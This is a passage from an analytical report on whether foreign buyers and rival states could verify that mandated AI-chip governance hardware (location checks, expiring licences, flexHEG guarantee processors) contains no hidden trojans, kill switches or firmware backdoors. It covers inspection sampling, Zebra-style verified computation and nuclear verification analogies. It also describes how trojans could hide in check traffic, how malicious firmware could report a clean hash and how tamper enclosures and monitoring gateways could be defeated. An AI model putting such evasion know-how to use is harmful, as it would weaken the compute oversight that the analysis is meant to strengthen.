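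The bill could hinder inspections. The committee's version calls for reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. A chip that an inspector has opened and photographed can no longer respond to a location challenge, so without an exemption, a foreign laboratory checking for trojans could look like a smuggler. A June 2026 version of the bill in the files of the House Rules Committee (2026) says only that the final rule "may include" the reporting duty, so the Commerce Department could exempt agreed inspections.

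The conclusion is mostly true, but the mandate doesn't create the problem. Buyers of ordinary AI chips already have it, and Actel's military chip contained hidden test functions that no law required. The best reply to the critics is therefore that a vendor could hide a trojan with or without a mandate.

### What a mandate adds to opportunity, cover and motive

That reply shows that a trojan is possible with or without a mandate, but not that it is equally likely or equally hard to find in both cases. A mandate could give someone a better opportunity to insert a trojan, a better way to hide it or a stronger reason to want one.

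A mandate gives the chip's designer little new opportunity to insert a trojan, because its engineers already write the RTL and it already controls the firmware updates. A government gains more, because it gets a reason to talk to those engineers about what the chip should contain, and it might certify the result or supply part of the design. Criminals and foreign spies also gain if the mandate adds code that accepts messages from outside, since that code may have flaws they can exploit without having put anything in the chip.

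Cover is where a mandate can matter most. Suppose that an inspector starts with a one in a thousand suspicion that a chip has a hidden remote kill switch, then finds a circuit through which a network message can stop the chip. Assume that every chip with a hidden switch has such a circuit, and that 1% of honest chips have one for some innocent purpose such as testing. The chance that this chip has a hidden switch is now:

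0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

That would justify a much closer look. But if the law requires an expiring licence that vendors can revoke remotely, every honest chip has such a circuit too. The 0.01 in the formula becomes 1, so finding the circuit leaves the chance at 0.1%. The inspector must then work out every condition that could activate the circuit.

A location check that cannot lock the chip would give a trojan less cover. The chip would still regularly exchange unpredictable numbers with an outside server and use its signing key, so someone could disguise a trigger or a leak as part of that traffic. But a circuit that can stop the chip could not pass as part of the check. A published specification would reduce the cover further, because an inspector would know which messages and connections to expect and could treat any others as suspicious.

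A mandate could strengthen or weaken the motive for hiding functions in a chip. A government that can locate chips through a declared check has less need for a hidden tracker, but it may want one if smugglers learn to defeat the declared check. A mandate could also weaken a vendor's reasons to refuse to add a hidden function. A vendor that hides a kill switch on its own initiative risks losing foreign customers if they find out, but one that already builds controls for the government can more easily pass off the kill switch as a mistake in the official mechanism.

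| Mandate | Added opportunity | Added cover |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits | None on the chip | None |
| Location check in firmware | Small for the vendor, more for outside hackers | Some, for triggers and leaks in the check's messages |
| Expiring licence in new silicon | More, especially for a government that helps specify it | A lot, for anything that can slow or stop the chip |

The critics' argument is therefore weak against the Chip Security Act as the committee approved it, because audits or a software update could satisfy that version. It would be much stronger against the bill Foster intends to introduce in 2027, which would require anyone operating an advanced AI processor to have a licence. If the chips themselves enforced that requirement, they would contain a declared kill switch, and foreign buyers would have good reason to ask what else could activate it.

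## 2016 to 2026: What a buyer or a foreign state could confirm

A buyer who wants to know what else could activate a declared lock needs material that vendors and foundries normally keep to themselves. Each of the four claims about a chip calls for something different:

| Claim | What an inspector needs | Closest public precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A full list of functions, including those for testing and debugging | VIA's datasheet, which named the C3's hidden mode but not its instructions |
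| Layout | RTL, netlist, layout and cell library | Open-source security chips such as OpenTitan |
| Silicon | Layout, cell library and chips to destroy | Four research chips whose designer supplied the layouts |
| Firmware | Source code, the tools to rebuild it and a way to read what is on the chip | Open-source system software such as seL4 |

An inspector can use the cell library to look up what each standard cell looks like and does. The library often belongs to the foundry or a specialist company, so the designer's consent may not be enough to get access to it.

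None of these precedents involves a leading AI chip, and no vendor or foundry appears to have publicly given an outside inspector the RTL, layout and cell library of one. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts. The hardware security academics among them said chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Intel has had partners review its security, but a review for accidental flaws is much narrower than a search for anything undeclared.

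### Four kinds of buyer

A company that buys a few dozen AI chips gets sealed packages and some documentation. It can inspect the circuit boards, watch the network traffic and compare the chips' behaviour with the published specification. It can't test the layout or silicon claims, because it has no design files and few chips to spare. It could pay a laboratory, but Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* raises the question of why a user should trust a third party's inspection. Even an honest laboratory destroys the chips it reports on, so its findings can't directly cover the ones the buyer will use.

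A large cloud company can afford to destroy hundreds of chips, and its orders are big enough that a vendor might agree to a confidential review of the RTL and firmware. It can also replace parts it doesn't trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of Amazon, which is fitting other network cards to servers built around Nvidia's chips. Google designs its own AI accelerators, so it can read their RTL, although it still depends on a foundry. But a clean report from an American cloud company would not reassure a foreign state that suspects the US government of influencing both the vendor and the cloud company.

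An allied state could ask Washington to press the vendor for access, and could offer inspectors with security clearances. With the layout, the cell library and a few chips, the state's laboratories could test the silicon claim for selected blocks. The layout claim would be harder to test. The inspectors could rerun the design tools to see whether the RTL produces the same layout. But Baker and colleagues warn that the tools may give a different result each time, and that companies use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores on a single design. Equivalence checking avoids rerunning the tools, but the inspectors would still have to search the RTL for undeclared logic.

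A rival state is the least likely party to get the design files, even if it has excellent laboratories and plenty of chips to destroy. The vendor would fear for its trade secrets, and American export rules would probably prevent the transfer. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the design data for leading AI chips. A state with a stolen layout could compare it with photographs of a chip, and a match would show that the layout is genuine. But the state would still have to interpret billions of gates without a specification it could rely on.

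### Firmware that changes after the inspection

Even a perfect inspection of an AI chip's circuits would not show what the chip will do later, because its behavior also depends on firmware. AI chips contain small general-purpose processors that manage the rest of the chip. The circuits determine which instructions these processors can run, and the firmware determines which of those they run. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia chip reportedly has 10 to 40 of these processors, and some have access to everything on the chip, including its memory controllers.

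For example, an update to a location check could add a step that compares each challenge with a secret value and slows the chip almost to a halt if they match. The update would not move any transistor or wire, so photographs of the circuits would look the same before and after.

Secure boot limits who can make such a change. When the chip starts, it checks the firmware's digital signature and runs only code that the manufacturer has signed. The signature shows who issued the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the code does, so secure boot mainly protects buyers who trust the vendor.

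A suspicious buyer could ask for the source code, rebuild the firmware and compare the result with the vendor's file. The buyer must then find out which file is on the chip. A chip can report a hash, a short fingerprint of its firmware, but Baker and colleagues point out that the firmware helps produce this report, so malicious code could report the hash of a clean version. They suggest opening some chips and scanning the memory that holds the first code to run. Manufacturers often burn this code into the chip permanently. If it is clean, it can check the next piece of firmware, which can check the one after that.

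The buyer could then refuse all further updates, but would miss repairs to accidental flaws. It might be better for the chip to accept an update only if both the vendor and the buyer have signed it, so that neither could change the firmware alone. However, a government that relies on the location check would worry that the buyer might block an update that closes a loophole.

### How many chips to destroy

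An inspector looking for a trojan in the masks needs to examine only one chip if all the chips were made with the same masks. The inspector needs to examine many more if only some chips have the trojan, for example because someone made one batch with a different mask.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of a large shipment contains a trojan and an inspector destroys *n* chips chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance, the inspector needs:

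*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The inspector must also recognise the trojan. If each altered chip in the sample has an independent 50% chance of passing the inspection, *p* falls by half and the sample has to be about twice as large:

| Share of chips with a trojan | Sample if the inspector always recognises it | Sample if the inspector recognises it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
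| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The last column is optimistic because if the trojan consists of look-alike cells, the inspector will miss it on every chip, and a larger sample won't help.

At the earlier estimate of 30,000 microscope hours for one AI processor, a single microscope would take about 1,000 years to photograph 299 of them. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several copies of the chip, each stripped down to a different layer. This works well for a trojan in the masks. But if only 1% of chips are altered, the inspector would need 299 chips for each layer, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

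The formula also assumes that the shipment is much larger than the sample. If ten chips in a shipment of 1,000 contain a trojan, the buyer would have to destroy 258, about a quarter of the shipment, for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one chip has the trojan, the buyer would have to destroy 950 for the same chance.

An attacker who wants to spy on one customer can alter only the chips that go to that customer. These might be only one in 10,000 of the chips the vendor sells, but all of the chips in one data centre. Inspections by other customers would then reveal nothing, while the targeted customer would need to open just one chip to find the alteration. States that pool their inspections should therefore each contribute chips from their own shipments.

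The buyer also has to choose the sample after delivery, by a method the vendor can't predict. A dishonest vendor who knew which chips were going to the laboratory could make sure those were clean.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes assigning chips to customers at random, so that nobody could steer a bad batch to a particular buyer. It also proposes testing one finished device in 1,000 and taking detailed photographs of at least some of those. If 1,000 altered devices got into the supply, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance falls to about 10% with 100 altered devices and to 0.1% with a single one. The scheme therefore protects an agreement about thousands of chips much better than it protects the few chips that handle a state's most sensitive work.

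### A small trusted chip beside a large untrusted one

Since nobody can realistically inspect a whole accelerator, several proposals move the governance logic to a chip that is easier to check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, describes the most detailed of these, flexHEG.

In this design, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt whatever leaves, and sign statements about how the owner has used the chip. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the keys and can blow microscopic fuses that disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor's design would be open source, so a foreign state could examine its RTL without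 learning the AI chip's trade secrets.

This small chip would be much quicker to photograph if it were made at an older process node. If it covered four square millimetres at the 65 nm node, photographing one chip would take about 50 hours at the pace of the 2023 photography study. A government could photograph a sample of 299 in about two months with ten microscopes.

But an old, simple chip may be too slow for everything flexHEG is supposed to do. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. At an old node, that would take a much larger chip. A chip that only stores a key and answers location challenges could be far simpler.

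The accelerator remains unverified. If all its traffic passes through the guarantee processor, any secret a trojan tries to send out will be encrypted and therefore harder to read. A cheat code could still arrive hidden in ordinary data, and a timebomb needs no message. Baker and colleagues add that an inspector would have to confirm that the security chip is connected to the rest of the system and is not a decoy.

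FlexHEG can also become a kill switch, because its firmware could require regular updates, for example every three months, and stop the AI chip if the owner doesn't install them. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. For a foreign buyer, who sets the rules could matter more than whether the circuit contains a trojan.

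Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. A trojan in one processor then wouldn't be enough to get a false statement approved. But either bloc could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge a similar risk of sabotage. Using three processors and a majority vote would reduce this risk if the blocs could find a third manufacturer that wouldn't side with either of them.

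### Keeping owners out while letting inspectors in

An enclosure that destroys its keys when opened will also destroy them when an inspector opens it. This hardly matters for a random sample, since the inspector will destroy those chips anyway.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for security hardware. Their makers publish little about how the devices resist tampering, probably because the details would help attackers. A foreign state can't judge an enclosure whose design it isn't allowed to see. It also can't rule out a trojan in the sensors and disabling circuit, the parts best placed to shut down a chip.

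If the vendor does disclose the design, inspectors from a rival state will learn how to defeat it, and they may be the people the enclosure is supposed to stop. The enclosure would therefore have to withstand someone who had studied its design and practised on hundreds of samples. Participants in the workshop behind *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* listed protection against attackers with those resources as an open problem.

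Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a lower standard, in which a device must reveal tampering but need not prevent it. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras this way. Tamper evidence suits a location check or a usage report, because the other side can respond once it discovers a violation. It is not enough for a lock that must hold against an owner who no longer cares about getting caught.

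Inspectors could also choose their samples before the vendor loads any keys and while the test ports are still open. The vendor could then close the ports and load the keys in front of the inspectors. That would protect the keys without hiding the circuits, although the inspectors would have to watch the remaining chips until somebody sealed them.

### Factories under joint supervision

Rival states could also supervise the manufacture of a security chip together. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, someone from each bloc would always be present in the factory, along with cameras. The machines could be set to make no other design unless the overseers authorised it. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips at randomly chosen sites, and the chips would travel in tamper-evident packaging.

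Aarne and Petrie consider it extremely difficult to get even a few altered chips past all of these checks. That is plausible for one agreed design on a dedicated production line. Such an arrangement would be much harder for AI accelerators, because only a few foundries can make them and those foundries' production lines also handle other customers' secret designs. No leading foundry appears to have accepted foreign observers on such terms.

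Supervising the factory mainly helps confirm that the chip matches the agreed design. If that design contains a trojan, the factory will reproduce it. Publishing the design may not be enough to prevent this, because a weakness can be hard to recognise even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a public American standard for generating random numbers. They therefore suggest that the most distrustful states design the chip together and make each other justify every choice.

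### Checking the answers instead of the circuits

A buyer who can't trust a fast chip can still check its results. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposed pairing two custom chips. An untrusted foundry makes the fast chip, called the prover, which performs the computation. A trusted foundry with older technology makes a slower chip, called the verifier, which checks a proof of each answer with less work than repeating the computation would take.

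The Zebra system treats the computation as layers of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. The verifier starts with the claimed output and sends the prover queries about it. Each round of queries turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the input remains, which the verifier can check itself.

To defend a wrong answer, the prover has to replace a true polynomial with a false one, and needs the two to agree at a point the verifier picks at random. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points. If the prime is close to 2<sup>61</sup>, the chance of picking one of them is less than one in 10<sup>18</sup>.

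For *d* layers of *G* gates, an output of *m* numbers and a prime *q*, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is less than:

(⌈log<sub>2</sub> *m*⌉ + 5*d* log<sub>2</sub> *G*) / *q*

With 20 layers of 1,024 gates, 1,024 outputs and the same prime, this is about 4 in 10<sup>16</sup>. Repeating the computation would take 20,480 operations. The verifier's work grows with *d* log<sub>2</sub> *G* plus the size of the input and output, or roughly 2,250 in this example. However, each of the verifier's steps takes more computation, and the verifier needs some numbers that a trusted party has prepared in advance.

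This method catches any trojan that falsifies an answer, whatever its trigger and even if a microscope would miss it. But it doesn't stop a trojan from shutting down the prover. Wahby and colleagues must also assume that the prover can communicate only with the verifier, since otherwise it could leak data.

Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. Zebra matched or beat running everything on the trusted chip only if the untrusted chip's technology was more than a decade ahead and the computation suited the method. In the best cases it was two to three times better. AI workloads suit Zebra poorly because its circuits become very large when they handle comparisons, which many neural networks use, or the number formats that computers normally use.

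A less demanding method is to repeat a random sample of the work on a different chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes that a small trusted chip withhold the claimed answer and send only the inputs to an untrusted accelerator. The accelerator can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed answer. Accelerators may round numbers differently, so even without tampering their results can disagree slightly unless programmers control the order of the calculations. Sampling could also miss a trojan that falsifies a single important answer.

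### Watching the cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, and needs no chip that both sides trust. It cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable attacker.

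The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the other side, while the data centre's owner keeps the data. Later, the other side picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without revealing it. Glass splitters, which are much easier to inspect than processors, copy the light in the cables so that each side can see what the other's equipment sends.

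The sampling formula is the same as for chips, but checking a record doesn't destroy anything. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding one.

Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway meant to help catch an owner who hides computations. It changes the timing of messages and overwrites their unused parts, where a trojan might hide leaked data. A state that suspects its imported chips could use a similar gateway to protect itself. For a location check, that gateway could block everything except challenges and replies.

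The challenge sent in a location check could still be a cheat code that triggers a trojan. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol to produce random numbers that neither side controls, and a location check could do the same. The server would first send a hash of a secret number, which commits it to that number. The owner would reply with a number of its own. The server would then reveal its secret and start timing, and the chip would sign a combination of the two numbers. The server could not choose the result, but it could abandon attempts until the right value came up. For a 64-bit trigger, that would take about 10<sup>19</sup> attempts. A mandate could easily include this safeguard, though it wouldn't stop timebombs or triggers sent in other traffic.

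The working draft on low-trust verification recommends that researchers largely give up on building general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states would both trust. This is good advice for accelerators but less convincing for very simple chips, and the draft's approach still requires each side to have a small chip of its own that it trusts.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with the same problem for longer. They could confirm that a warhead is genuine by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and displays only whether the warhead passes. The warhead's owner must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the owner hasn't rigged the device.

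In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted device for such measurements. Designers had found it too hard to show that modern electronics contained no hidden switches.

Kütt and Glaser therefore built one from an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have reconstructed the processor's entire circuit from photographs and built working copies. In *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Kütt told Princeton Engineering that scientists "can literally check every transistor in the circuit".

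The processor's age is a second reason to trust it. Someone in the 1970s could hardly have planned a trojan to defeat an inspection device that nobody had designed yet. Wahby and colleagues similarly suggest that the trusted half of their system could run on a processor from before trojans became a concern. But companies still make the 6502, so a state could produce an altered copy and pass it off as old. Kütt and Glaser propose checking the chips with X-rays or confirming their age.

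The prototype clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, in 150 measurements of each. Each measurement took two to three minutes. The experiment used weak laboratory sources rather than warheads, so it shows that the old processor is powerful enough but not that two governments would accept it.

An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502, so this approach can't make an accelerator trustworthy. The 6502 is also too slow for a location check, because computing a modern signature would probably take it far longer than the few milliseconds the check is meant to measure. A simple chip from the 1990s or 2000s would be a better compromise. More importantly, rival governments spent decades on a device that only had to give a yes-or-no result, and still couldn't agree on its electronics.

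### How long trusted hardware would take

Some checks are possible much sooner than others. A 2025 United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, lists the location and amount of computing power among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Verifying these does not require proof that a chip contains no hidden functions.

Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about security features built into AI chips. They expect that without a major effort, these features will have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, which could mean replacing millions of chips. They also list as unsolved the problem of checking that a scanned chip matches the code its designer has disclosed, which is central to the silicon and layout claims.

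They are more hopeful overall, because states could combine several independent kinds of evidence. They consider whistleblower programs and interviews the closest to ready. These could also help with trojans, since an employee of the chip's designer who knows about a hidden function can reveal it even if it can't be found with a microscope. But a trojan may involve only one or two people, and a government could swear them to secrecy.

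A trusted data centre for checking AI work would face the same supply chain problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that both sides would need confidence in every company that contributed to the data centre's chips, and that building this confidence might take years of collaboration. Existing open-source processors are far slower than AI chips.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others in advanced AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. That is too slow to meet their own goal of deployment by 2027, which would instead require adding the hardware to existing chips. Ansari gives 18 months to four years for research and four more years for widespread deployment, or 5.5 to eight years in total. The two estimates are not fully independent, because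 Ansari's figures come from an earlier report by Aarne and colleagues.

If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, Ansari's figures would put widespread deployment between 2032 and 2034. The first deadline under the Chip Security Act could fall around the end of 2027. Foreign buyers' chips would then be subject to mandated location checks for years before those buyers could get hardware designed for them to inspect.

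*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the main obstacle to hardware governance is persuading companies and countries to adopt it rather than making it work. This may be true of a simple location check, which Nvidia can already provide, but not of a chip that has to convince a rival state, because nobody has yet shown how to verify one. The two obstacles are also connected, since a state is less likely to adopt a chip it can't check.

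*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for states that can't agree on any trusted hardware. They could disconnect their AI chips from power and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. The inspectors would not need a layout, a microscope or any knowledge of the circuits, but the owners would lose all use of the chips.
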